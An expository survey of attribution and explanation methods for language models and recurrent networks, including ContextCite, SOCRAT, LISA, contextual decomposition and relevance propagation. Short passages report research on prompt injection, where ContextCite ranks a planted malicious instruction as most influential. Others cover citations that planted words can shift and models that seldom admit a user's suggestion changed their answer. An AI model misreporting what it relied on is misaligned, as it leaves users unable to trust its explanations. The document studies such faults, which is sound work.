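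Unlike deletion, sampling measures the effect of replacing a word with another plausible one. In "not bad", suppose the language model generates "bad" and "good" equally often and the classifier gives "not good" 0.1. The average score is then 0.4, and "bad" has an importance of 0.3 instead of the 0.2 found by deletion. Sampling can also make a decisive word look unimportant if the word is predictable from context, because the language model then almost always generates the original word and the average stays close to the original score. The importance therefore depends on the language model's predictions as well as the classifier's behavior.

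Researchers still erase tokens in different ways when they study large language models. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) use the padding token as a replacement. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the vector of the end-of-text token. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) removes the tokens entirely, for example to test whether removing a hint from the question changes the answer.

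The prompt-sensitivity study uses a mask token, which it describes as a clean baseline. A mask token is a clean baseline only if the model has learned what it means. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this is true of its own model, which was trained to fill in masked tokens at every position. Models that only predict the next token are not trained to do this, and they have not learned to treat padding tokens or zero vectors as signs of missing text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing results only when they use the same replacement.

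Hase and colleagues explain why unfamiliar replacements are a problem even though the score does change. Suppose somebody trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Each word's score is compared with the score for the mask token alone, which never appeared in the sentiment training. The mask token's score depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, so part of each explanation does too. But people expect an importance score to reflect what the classifier learned from data.

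Their remedy is to add texts with randomly masked words to the training data, so that the classifier learns how to handle them. This made the classifiers much less sensitive to masking, but lowered their accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across the six datasets. It also requires training the classifier differently, so it can't repair the explanation of a classifier already in use.

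## Linking parts of the input to parts of a generated text

When a classifier outputs one label, an explanation can give each input word one score. A translation system outputs a whole sentence, and different input words matter to different parts of it. If the system translates "Students said they looked forward to his class" into German, a single score for "class" could show that the word affects the translation, but not which part. A full explanation needs a score for every pair of an input token and an output token. An eight-word sentence with an eight-word translation would have 64 scores, which are hard to take in at once.

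Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, therefore treat the scores as links in a graph between input tokens and output tokens. They then divide the graph into a few groups, each containing the input tokens that matter most to certain output tokens. Their method, SOCRAT, only needs to send sentences to the system and read its output.

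### From varied sentences to groups of words

SOCRAT first uses a variational autoencoder to produce many variants of the input sentence. One network turns the sentence into a list of averages and a list of spreads. The method uses these to draw a random vector, which a second network turns back into a sentence. Training makes nearby vectors produce similar sentences. Variants of the sentence about the students include "Students said they looked forward to his history" and "Producers said they looked forward to his cities". A larger spread gives more varied but less sensible sentences, such as "What said they can miss them as too."

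The system under study translates all the variants. For each token of the original translation, SOCRAT then fits a logistic regression that predicts whether the token appears in the translation of a variant:

P(output token j appears) = σ(θ₁ⱼφ₁ + θ₂ⱼφ₂ + … + θₙⱼφₙ), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here φᵢ is 1 if the variant still contains input token i and 0 if it doesn't, and θᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between input token i and output token j. This resembles LIME's linear model, but with a separate fit for every output token. The regression is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior guess about the weights and updates it with the data. Each link therefore has a margin of uncertainty, which is wide if the variants provide little information about it.

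Suppose a system translates "I am tired" into Spanish as "estoy cansado". It translates the variant "I am ready" as "estoy listo", which keeps "estoy" but loses "cansado", and "I was tired" as "estaba cansado", which does the opposite. After many such variants, the regressions might give these links:

| | "estoy" | "cansado" |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 1.0 |
| "am" | 3.0 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.2 |
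| "tired" | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 3.5 ± 0.2 |

A weight of 3.0 means that the presence of "am" multiplies the odds of "estoy" by e³, or about 20, if the other words stay the same.

The last step divides the tokens into groups, keeping the total weight of the links between groups as low as possible because the explanation leaves those links out. There are six ways to form two groups that each have at least one input token and one output token. Putting "I" and "am" with "estoy", and "tired" with "cansado", cuts links worth 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. Moving "I" to the group with "cansado" cuts links worth 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2. The other four divisions all cut at least one of the two strong links, so the first division is best.

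But the link between "I" and "cansado" is very uncertain and might be strong. The link is plausible, since a plural subject would turn "cansado" into "cansados". SOCRAT accounts for this uncertainty by adding the largest margins among the cut links to the total, and the user sets how many to add. With one margin, the total is 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 for the first division and 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 for the second, so "I" moves to the group with "cansado". When there are many groups, SOCRAT ranks them by how little link weight they share with the rest of the graph.

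The regression records only whether an original word is still present, not what replaced it or where it now appears. It counts a synonym in the translation as a missing token. Like LIME, it adds up the effects of single words, so it can miss combinations such as "not bad".

### Known links, known biases and a human translator

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested SOCRAT on a pronunciation dictionary with about 130,000 entries, each pairing a word with its sounds, such as "vowels" with V AW1 AH0 L Z. They labeled by hand which letters go with which sounds in 100 randomly chosen entries. The variants were other dictionary words that differ from the original by at most two edits. SOCRAT's error rate was only about ten percentage points higher than that of a specialized alignment program trained on the whole dictionary.

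The result shows that SOCRAT can find real regularities, since its links between letters and sounds correctly describe a pattern across similar dictionary entries. But the dictionary stores every word with its pronunciation, so looking up "vowels" involves no step that turns single letters into sounds.

For translation from English to German, the researchers used 100 variants per sentence and three translators: Microsoft's Azure service, a neural network with attention, and a native German speaker. They asked the German speaker to translate the distorted English sentences in one go, word for word where necessary. All three translated the sentence about the students differently, but SOCRAT grouped the words in mostly the same way for each translator, around the sentence's two phrases.

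The links were strongest for the human translator. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the human's translations may have been more consistent because a person remembers the previous sentences, while the two systems translate each sentence without that memory. The instruction to translate word for word may also have strengthened the links.

The human translator's graph summarizes how the German changed when the English changed. It doesn't describe what happened in the translator's brain. The graphs for Azure and the neural network come from the same procedure and the same kind of data, so they can't reveal more about the computation inside those systems. SOCRAT's output contains no internal quantities, but the researchers separately compared the neural network's groups with its attention weights, which are internal, and the two broadly agreed on one example sentence.

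SOCRAT was more informative about systems with faults. The researchers trained a deliberately simple dialogue system on about 14 million exchanges from film subtitles. It answered "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" with "I don't know", which looks sensible. The researchers used SOCRAT with 50 variants of the question and found that only "What" and "you" had much effect on the reply. The system had probably memorized a stock reply to questions of this form.

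In another test, the researchers deliberately biased the training data. They took about 6,000 English–French sentence pairs in which the French was informal, for example using "tu" for "you", and put "However" in front of the English. They added a million pairs without that word and trained a translation network on the mixture. The network translated "However, you might think this is good" as a sentence beginning "Tu peux penser". SOCRAT found strong links from "However" to "tu" and "peux", but no strong link from "you" to a second "tu" later in the sentence. When the researchers removed "However", the network switched to formal French.

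They also looked for gender bias in Azure's translations of simple English sentences into French. The service tended to use masculine forms for doctors, professors and talented people, and feminine forms for charming people and dancers. SOCRAT linked "doctor" to the masculine "ce" ("this") and "charming" to "danseuse", the feminine word for a dancer. In a plural sentence that required no choice of gender, the links between unrelated words were much weaker. These examples show how to locate a suspected bias, but a few chosen sentences can't show how common it is.

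### In what sense the links are causal

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the links causal because they come from changing the input and observing the output. This method gives better evidence of causation than a correlation in existing translations, where a third factor could produce both an English word and a French one. But the links don't show the steps between the input text and the output text.

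Even in this limited sense, a single link can mislead, because the autoencoder often changes several words at once. If "looked" and "forward" usually disappear together, the regression can barely separate their effects. Removing "However" on its own was a more direct test than the graph, and confirmed the link to informal French.

A translation network also uses the words it has already produced to choose the next one. In French, "peux" has to agree with "tu", so "However" may have affected "peux" only by making the network choose "tu" first. The graph has no links between output tokens, so it shows a direct line from "However" to "peux" whether or not the effect came through "tu".

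### Attributing an answer to its context

Researchers now ask a similar question about language models that answer from supplied documents. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines context attribution as finding the parts of the supplied text that led a model to generate a particular statement. The paper distinguishes this from finding text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no source supports the statement, but attribution should still point to the misread sentence.

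ContextCite removes random subsets of the context's sentences, keeping each one with probability one half. For each shortened context, it computes the probability p that the model would produce the same statement:

p = P(statement | shortened context, question, response so far)

Because the earlier part of the response stays fixed, the score excludes any effect the input has by changing earlier sentences of the response. SOCRAT's links mix such effects with direct ones. The method then fits a linear model to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, unlike a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. The fit penalizes the total size of the weights, so most sentences get a weight of zero.

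ContextCite needed only 32 shortened versions of a 98-sentence context to find the two sentences that mattered for an answer about the weather in Antarctica. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that a piece of generated text often depends on only a few sources, so the fit can succeed with fewer runs than there are sources.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how much less likely the original statement became. They also tested how well the scores predicted the effect of other random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Attention weights came close for the model Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. Someone inspecting a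 suspicious answer can use this ranking without knowing anything about the model's hidden states.

Removing every token in turn would give exact single-token effects, but a prompt of n tokens would need n runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that an algorithm can estimate all n effects to within an error proportional to ε with a number of runs that grows only as

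√(log(1/ε)) / ε

regardless of how long the prompt is. They also prove that no algorithm in their setting can do substantially better. The guarantee requires the model's score to be "stable": when it is written as a series in how strongly each token is suppressed, the higher-order terms have to shrink quickly. The algorithm suppresses tokens gradually through the attention scores and computes derivatives through the whole network, so it needs full access to the model. Yet its result is still a list of numbers saying how the output would change if a token were missing. Access to the inside of a network doesn't by itself produce an explanation of what happens there.

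### Facts that are also in the weights

A language model may answer from the supplied text, from what it learned in training, or from both. Suppose a sentence in a document says that a command works in an old version of a programming library, and the model learned the same fact in training. Removing the sentence may barely change the answer, so the sentence gets a low score. Erasing one word at a time missed the importance of "superb" and "brilliant" because of the same redundancy, but here one of the two copies is in the model's weights, and no change to the prompt can remove it.

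In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared how ContextCite and three other methods ranked input passages before and after three models were trained further on a collection of documents. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages, three from that collection and three from documents outside the further training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most, agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56.

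They also adapted the methods to predict which passages came from the training documents. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. A user therefore can't tell from a low score whether a passage was irrelevant or merely repeated something the model had learned.

Trinh and colleagues call the changed rankings unfaithful because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its importance. Whether it should depends on what the score is for. If the extra training made the model rely less on a passage, a lower score is an accurate measure of that reliance. But it would mislead someone trying to find which documents contain the evidence, who might discard a good source because of its low score.

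### Attribution from text alone

ContextCite needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its output, and many commercial services don't supply them. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, use only prompts and responses. They first train a network to give a low score, called the energy, to real prompt–response pairs and a high one to mismatched pairs or responses written by someone else. They then train a second network to pick prompt sentences that have low energy when paired with a chosen response sentence, so that the rest of the prompt has high energy with it. This resembles the three-player game for learned rationales, with the energy network replacing both predictors.

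Tests of the method used short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. The target model wrote a new biography from the selected facts and another from the remaining facts. A separate network scored how well each new text supported the original sentence. The table gives the first score minus the second, so higher values are better.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Rezaee and colleagues | 0.108 | 0.228 |
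| LIME, adapted to text-only access | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The target model's own ratings of the sentences | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words between fact and sentence | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |

Rezaee and colleagues write that their method beats the models' own explanations, but their figures show this only for Llama. On a different measure, the similarity between the new sentences and the original, both models' ratings scored poorly, at −0.099 for Llama and −0.065 for Gemma. Simple word matching scored about 0.24 for both models, ten times as much as the trained method.

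The method uses fewer queries than LIME when there are more than 20 prompts to explain. LIME needed 1,000 queries for every prompt, whereas this method used 20,000 in training and none afterwards. It predicts which sentences probably mattered from patterns in other prompts and responses, without testing the target model on the prompt being explained. The researchers themselves call this observational rather than causal.

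### Asking a model what it relied on

Asking the model to cite its sources takes even less computation. Many systems already attach citations to their answers, and readers will probably assume that the answer came from the cited passage. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether superficial word overlap can lead a model to cite a passage. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, then ran the model again.

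In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still in the prompt. Across four sets of questions, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of cases. Without the planted words the rate is zero, because the prompt is identical to the original and the model's output involves no randomness. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers did no better.

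Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Their test doesn't quite measure faithfulness, because a citation that moves may have been accurate in the original prompt, and one that stays put may still have been added after the model had settled on the answer. The test does show that a few matching words can be enough to attract a citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) similarly reports, from experiments on the hidden quantities of Llama-3.1-8B, that citations depended heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

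*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a model's statement of what it relied on with measured influence. The model receives a question with a user's suggested answer, and must end its response with a line beginning "RELIED ON" that names the information its answer depended on or reads "none". The researchers then run the question four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model first gave the suggested answer but gives it in at most one rerun. They count it as not influential if the model gives that answer in at least three reruns, or didn't adopt the suggestion at first. They drop cases with exactly two matches.

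They asked 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. The table shows how often some of the models credited the suggestion. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on suggestions that were influential and on those that weren't, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
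| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

None of the eleven leading models did better than GPT-5.5. Most of the models rarely reported that a suggestion had changed their answer, while GPT-5 mini reported this almost regardless of whether it was true. Performance also depended on where the information appeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.96 when the answer came from an answer key in its system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation.

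The training in the last row uses the model's own responses and replaces only the final line with the correct statement. On a smaller test of 105 questions, it raised the scores of four open models to between 0.85 and 0.90. But a rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it, without consulting any model, scored between 0.76 and 0.89 overall. In the harder cases, where the answer agrees with the suggestion but the model might have given it anyway, the rule can only score 0.50, while three of the trained models scored between 0.74 and 0.82. So these three had learned to do more than notice agreement, though less than their overall scores suggest.

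Training a model to admit the influence in its reasoning (the text it writes before answering) didn't have the same effect. Admissions in the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the final line stayed at 0.50.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a similar split. They inserted words into questions, such as "secretly" in "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office", and recorded whether the model's decision changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word. Before training, the correlation between the two was near zero. They then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the actual changes rose above 0.66, but the models' explanations still failed to mention the influential words. Rewarding explanations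 that mentioned a word exactly when it changed the decision raised the correlation for explanations to as much as 0.664.

Models can also misjudge the effect of information they haven't yet received. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), models that process both text and images saw only one of two inputs and predicted the answer they would give with both. Across 64 comparisons with varied wordings of the question, the answers changed more than predicted in 52 and less than predicted in 4. The predictions also depended on the wording. Removing a remark that repeating the current answer is normal when the missing input adds nothing raised the median predicted change on one dataset from 10.3% to 32.0%.

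A model could get better at making such statements without inspecting its own computation. For example, it could learn that suggestions tend to change its answers to obscure questions, and attribute its answer to the user's suggestion whenever a question looks obscure. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim that the model's attributions are accurate, but not that it introspects. Their labels also miss some influence, because a suggestion that only strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway counts as not influential, even if the model used the suggestion.

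## Following the prediction score through a recurrent network

A recurrent network takes in a text one token at a time, so a researcher can cut the text off after any token and see what the network predicts so far. In *LISA*, Gupta and Schütze (2018) used this to explain how a network recognizes the relation between two things in a sentence. Their main example, taken from a longer sentence, is "demolition was the cause of terror". Marker tokens before and after "demolition" and "terror" identify the two things to relate. The correct label is that the first caused the second.

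### The jump in "demolition was the cause of terror"

The network has one recurrent part that reads from left to right, one that reads from right to left, and a third that combines them. With wₜ for the vector of token t, the first and third parts compute

lₜ = φ(U₁wₜ + W₁lₜ₋₁)

sₜ = φ(lₜ + rₜ + W₃sₜ₋₁)

Here φ is a non-linear function, lₜ is the left-to-right state, rₜ is the right-to-left state, and sₜ is the combined state. For a text of k tokens, the network computes its scores as softmax(V sₖ + d), where V and d are learned. LISA runs the network on each prefix (the text up to a certain token) as a separate text and records the score for the known label.

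At each step, the network reads a window of three, five or seven neighboring tokens rather than a single token. For this sentence, the window holds the current token, the one before it and the one after it.

| Prefix ends with | Window at that step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| marker before "demolition" | (nothing), marker, demolition | 0.10 |
| demolition | marker, demolition, marker | 0.25 |
| marker after "demolition" | demolition, marker, was | 0.29 |
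| was | marker, was, the | 0.30 |
| the | was, the, cause | 0.35 |
| cause | the, cause, of | 0.39 |
| of | cause, of, marker | 0.77 |
| marker before "terror" | of, marker, terror | 0.98 |
| terror | marker, terror, marker | 1.00 |
| marker after "terror" | terror, marker, (nothing) | 1.00 |

Gupta and Schütze link the word "of" to the sudden rise from 0.39 to 0.77 and conclude that prepositions combined with verbs are key features for the network. But "of" was already in the window one step earlier, when the score was only 0.39. The only new token at the jump is the marker before "terror". The trajectory doesn't show whether the rise comes from that marker, from "of" moving to the middle of the window, where different weights apply to it, or from the three tokens together.

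A second procedure, example2pattern, turns the trajectory into a phrase. It finds the first prefix whose score reaches a threshold τ and returns that prefix's last window. With τ = 0.5, it returns "cause of" and the marker. Gupta and Schütze tried thresholds of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and chose 0.5 because its patterns looked the most salient and interpretable on inspection. For this sentence, all four thresholds give the same phrase because the score jumps from 0.39 to 0.77. A threshold of 0.8 would have returned "of", the marker and "terror", which doesn't include a word expressing causation.

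They describe the extracted phrase as the one that contributes most to the score, but the procedure returns the phrase at which the score first crosses the threshold, even if another phrase raised it more. If a score went from 0.10 to 0.48 and then to 0.51, the procedure would return the phrase at the second step. Scores can also fall again, as in "person was born in location", where the score for the birthplace relation dropped from 0.59 to 0.52 after the word "in".

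Gupta and Schütze applied example2pattern to correctly classified sentences from two datasets and judged the results by reading them. Many of the patterns look sensible, such as "caused by the" for sentences that mention an effect before its cause. Others are odd, such as "which cause acne", or contain very little information, such as "of the" for a part and its whole. Gupta and Schütze left testing how the network reacts to corrupted phrases for future work, so the published patterns show only that the explanations are plausible.

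### What a score trajectory measures

In a network that reads only from left to right, the hidden state after k words depends on those k words alone. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2017), in *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*, followed the scores of such networks on heartbeat recordings and on images of handwritten digits fed in as sequences of pixels. They applied the output layer to the hidden state at every step, although the network itself applies it only at the end. Each score therefore comes from a state that the network passes through on its way to the final prediction.

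Gupta and Schütze's network, however, reads in both directions, so the combined state behind the score of 0.39 never occurs when the network processes the whole sentence. Its right-to-left part starts from "cause" on the prefix that ends with that word, but from the marker after "terror" on the full sentence. *When Only Time Will Tell* (2024) uses the name "restart-incremental" for running a model again from scratch on each longer prefix. *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (2020) tests bidirectional networks this way because dialogue systems and simultaneous translators have to act on unfinished input. The response to a prefix is what matters for those uses, but it explains a prediction from the full text only indirectly.

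In both cases, submitting each prefix as a complete text gives the same scores, so the researcher doesn't need access to the hidden states. A score trajectory is thus a form of word erasure in which the researcher always deletes the end of the text. Like other forms of erasure, it can give the network unfamiliar input, since few training texts end with "was the".

The position of a jump also depends on which end of the input the researcher starts from. In *Deep Motif Dashboard*, Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016) used the same idea before LISA to find the stretches of DNA that led a network to predict that a certain protein binds there. They extracted the nine letters around the sharpest change from a negative to a positive score. DNA has no natural reading direction for this task and their networks were bidirectional, so they computed one trajectory from each end. If a text has two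 words of praise and either is enough for a positive prediction, the two trajectories would jump at different words.

A score at the start of a text doesn't have to come from the input either. For the heartbeats that van der Westhuizen and Lasenby show, the network first predicts "normal", by far the largest class in its training data, and switches to the correct class only at the very end. They find the method useful for seeing how much of a sequence the network needs, but point out that it doesn't show how much each step contributed.

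### An early word that matters only later

An invented left-to-right network shows this limit exactly. It scores how positive phrases like "avoids every cliché" are. Its hidden state consists of two numbers, a memory m and a verdict v, which both start at 0. The word "avoids" sets m to 1, and "repeats" sets it to −1. The word "cliché" opens a gate that adds 2.2 × m to v. The positive score is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).

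| Text so far | m | v | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoids | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| avoids every | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| avoids every cliché | 1 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| repeats | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| repeats every | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| repeats every cliché | −1 | −2.2 | 0.1 |

Both trajectories are flat until the last word, which is the same in both. The final scores of 0.9 and 0.1 differ only because of the verb, yet the score does not change when the network reads the verb. The output layer uses only v, so the trajectory can't show that the network has stored anything in m. Real hidden states contain hundreds of numbers and produce only a handful of scores, so they can hold a lot of information that a trajectory misses.

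### Dividing an LSTM's score among its words

Other methods use the network's equations to work out where a score came from. They were mostly designed for the LSTM, which keeps a cell state cₜ besides its hidden state hₜ:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The sign ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate iₜ sets how much of the new material gₜ to add, and the output gate oₜ sets how much to pass on. The network computes the three gates and gₜ from the current word, the previous hidden state and constants called bias terms.

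Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, give each word a factor by which it multiplies the final evidence for a class. With W for the output weights of that class and T for the last step, the factor of word j is

exp(W(o_T ⊙ (tanh(cⱼ) − tanh(cⱼ₋₁))))

Multiplying all the factors together cancels the intermediate terms and leaves exp(W h_T), the quantity that the softmax uses. These factors closely resemble the steps in a score trajectory, except that they use the final output gate throughout.

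This version ignores what happens to a word's contribution afterwards. A word may change the cell state when it arrives, and later forget gates may remove the change. Murdoch and Szlam therefore also rewrite the final cell state as a sum over words:

c_T = Σⱼ (fⱼ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ f_T) ⊙ iⱼ ⊙ gⱼ

Each term is what the network wrote at word j, reduced by every later forget gate. To test whether such scores capture what an LSTM has learned, the researchers collected phrases with consistently high scores and built a classifier that searches a review for these phrases, strongest first, and returns the class of the first match. On Yelp reviews, the LSTM got 95.3% right. The phrase classifier got 86.5% with the corrected scores, 81.2% with the uncorrected ones and 65.0% with scores based on gradients. On film reviews, the correction did not help. The phrase classifier got 76.2% with it and 77.4% without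 it, while the LSTM got 87.3%.

The phrase classifier's errors show what the phrases leave out. It labeled a review positive because of "is a great", but the review went on to complain that Hollywood had squandered a great subject. The LSTM labeled it correctly. The formula credits word j with everything the network writes at step j, even though iⱼ and gⱼ also depend on earlier words through the hidden state. In the invented network, "cliché" would get all the credit and "avoids" none, as in the trajectory.

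### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, try to separate what a phrase does by itself from what it does together with other words. After choosing a phrase, they split the hidden state at every step into two parts:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

β comes from the phrase alone, and γ contains everything that involves other words. The phrase's score for each class is then W β_T.

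To carry the split through a step, they first have to divide each gate among its inputs, which is difficult because the gates are non-linear. As with Shapley values, they average over the orders in which the inputs could arrive. For two inputs y₁ and y₂ to a tanh, the share of y₁ is

½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

If both inputs are 1, each gets a share of 0.482, and together they make up tanh(2) = 0.964. Next comes the product of the input gate and the new material. Writing p for the phrase's share and r for the rest,

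i ⊙ g = iₚ ⊙ gₚ + (iₚ ⊙ gᵣ + iᵣ ⊙ gₚ + iᵣ ⊙ gᵣ)

The first product goes into β and the bracket into γ. Products of the phrase with a bias term also count towards the phrase. The method treats the forget gate the same way and repeats the procedure at every step.

Murdoch and colleagues give the example "used to be my favorite", which is negative although "favorite" is a positive word. In a network that handles this phrase, the prediction score may well turn negative only at "favorite", and all four rival methods, including the one by Murdoch and Szlam, scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. In a wider test on film reviews, Murdoch and colleagues looked for long passages whose sentiment is the opposite of the whole review's. They measured how well each method's scores separate positive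 passages from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradients 0.61, erasure 0.58, and Murdoch and Szlam's method 0.

Murdoch and colleagues also measured interactions between words. The interaction in "isn't a bad film" is the score of the whole phrase minus the scores of the negation and of the words it negates. The interactions for positive and negative negations formed clearly separate groups, and they conclude that their LSTM has learned a negation mechanism. The result shows that the network doesn't merely add the words together, but it doesn't identify which numbers in the cell state combine them.

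Much of this evidence also assumes that "favorite" should count as positive, which is how people understand the word, but a network could treat "my favorite" after "used to be" as one negative unit. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) adds that the decomposition is only an approximation and can divide credit incorrectly between the words and their interaction.

### Relevance propagation

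Relevance propagation works backwards. It starts with the network's score for one class before the softmax and passes this amount down, layer by layer, until it reaches the words. If a unit zⱼ is a weighted sum of lower units zᵢ, each lower unit receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. If two units contribute 4 and −1 to a sum of 3, and that sum has relevance 3, the units receive relevance 4 and −1.

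This rule doesn't cover an LSTM's gates, which multiply numbers where the rule expects a sum. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, give the gate no relevance and pass all of it to the number that the gate multiplies, which they call the source:

R(gate) = 0 and R(source) = R(product)

They argue that the gate has already had its effect by determining the size of the product, and so how much relevance the product receives from above. One forward and one backward pass cover all the words, whereas contextual decomposition needs a separate pass for each.

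A word's score depends on its context. When Arras and colleagues explained the class "very negative", "not" counted in favor of the class before words like "good" and against it before words like "horrible". The scores also helped explain errors. The network misclassified "it never fails to engage us" as negative, and the heat map suggests that the network responded to "fails" and ignored "never".

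### Tests with known answers

We can test all these methods on the invented network because we know its computation fully. The table breaks down the final score of 2.2 for "avoids every cliché".

| Method | "avoids" | "cliché" | Only for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the trajectory | 0 | 2.2 | – |
| Murdoch and Szlam | 0 | 2.2 | – |
| Contextual decomposition | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Relevance propagation | 2.2 | 0 | – |
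| Erasing one word | 2.2 | 2.2 | – |

Each row follows correctly from its method's rules. Contextual decomposition gives the best summary, because neither word has any effect without the other. Relevance propagation assigns no relevance to "cliché" because that word only opens a gate. But the method's backward pass also assigns relevance to hidden numbers, and here it would assign 2.2 to m at the step before "cliché". A trajectory can't provide this kind of fact about internal computation, and a heat map of the words leaves it out.

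In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) tested explanations on LSTMs that had a single hidden unit and received a sequence of numbers, two of which mattered. Fifty networks learned to add the two numbers, and another 50 learned to subtract the second from the first. All of them did this almost perfectly, so a good explanation should assign the first number its own value, and the second its value if it was added or the negative of its value if it was subtracted.

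Most methods passed the addition task, with correlations above 0.99. Subtraction was harder because the network has to keep track of which number came first. For subtraction, the table gives the correlation between each number and its relevance, which should be 1 for the first number and −1 for the second, and the share of all relevance that went to the two numbers.

| Method | First number | Second number | Share |
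|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% |
| Erasure (setting a number to zero) | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49% |
| Relevance propagation, gate gets none | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% |
| Relevance propagation, gate gets a proportional share | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15% |

The two versions of relevance propagation differ only in their rule for gates, so that rule determines whether the method works. Erasure probably failed because the networks had not been trained on sequences with only one relevant number. For contextual decomposition, Arras and colleagues suspect that gates close to fully open or fully shut make its division inaccurate. On film reviews, however, contextual decomposition identified influential words nearly as well as relevance propagation did.

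They call the test necessary but not sufficient. It is also limited because the known answer is only the function that the network computes, the first number minus the second. A linear regression fitted to the network's outputs could recover that function without looking inside the network. A method that passes the test divides the output correctly, but it does not necessarily show how one hidden unit remembers which number came first.

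### Defaults stored in the weights

*Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) extended contextual decomposition so that a researcher can choose which products to count. The researcher can also track how much of the score comes from the bias terms, which highlighting words cannot show, as well as how much comes from a phrase. The paper applied this method to an LSTM language model choosing between the singular and plural forms of a verb, in sentences such as "The boys near the car greet". The table shows how often the correct form scored higher, first with the full network and then with only one part of the score kept.

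| Subject and nearer noun | Full network | Subject only | Bias terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| singular, plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| plural, singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| plural, plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% |

The bias terms almost always favor the singular. In this calculation, the words of the sentence affect the result only by controlling the gates. The singular is the default, and a plural verb needs evidence from the subject, even though the plural forms of the tested verbs occurred over five times as often in the training text.

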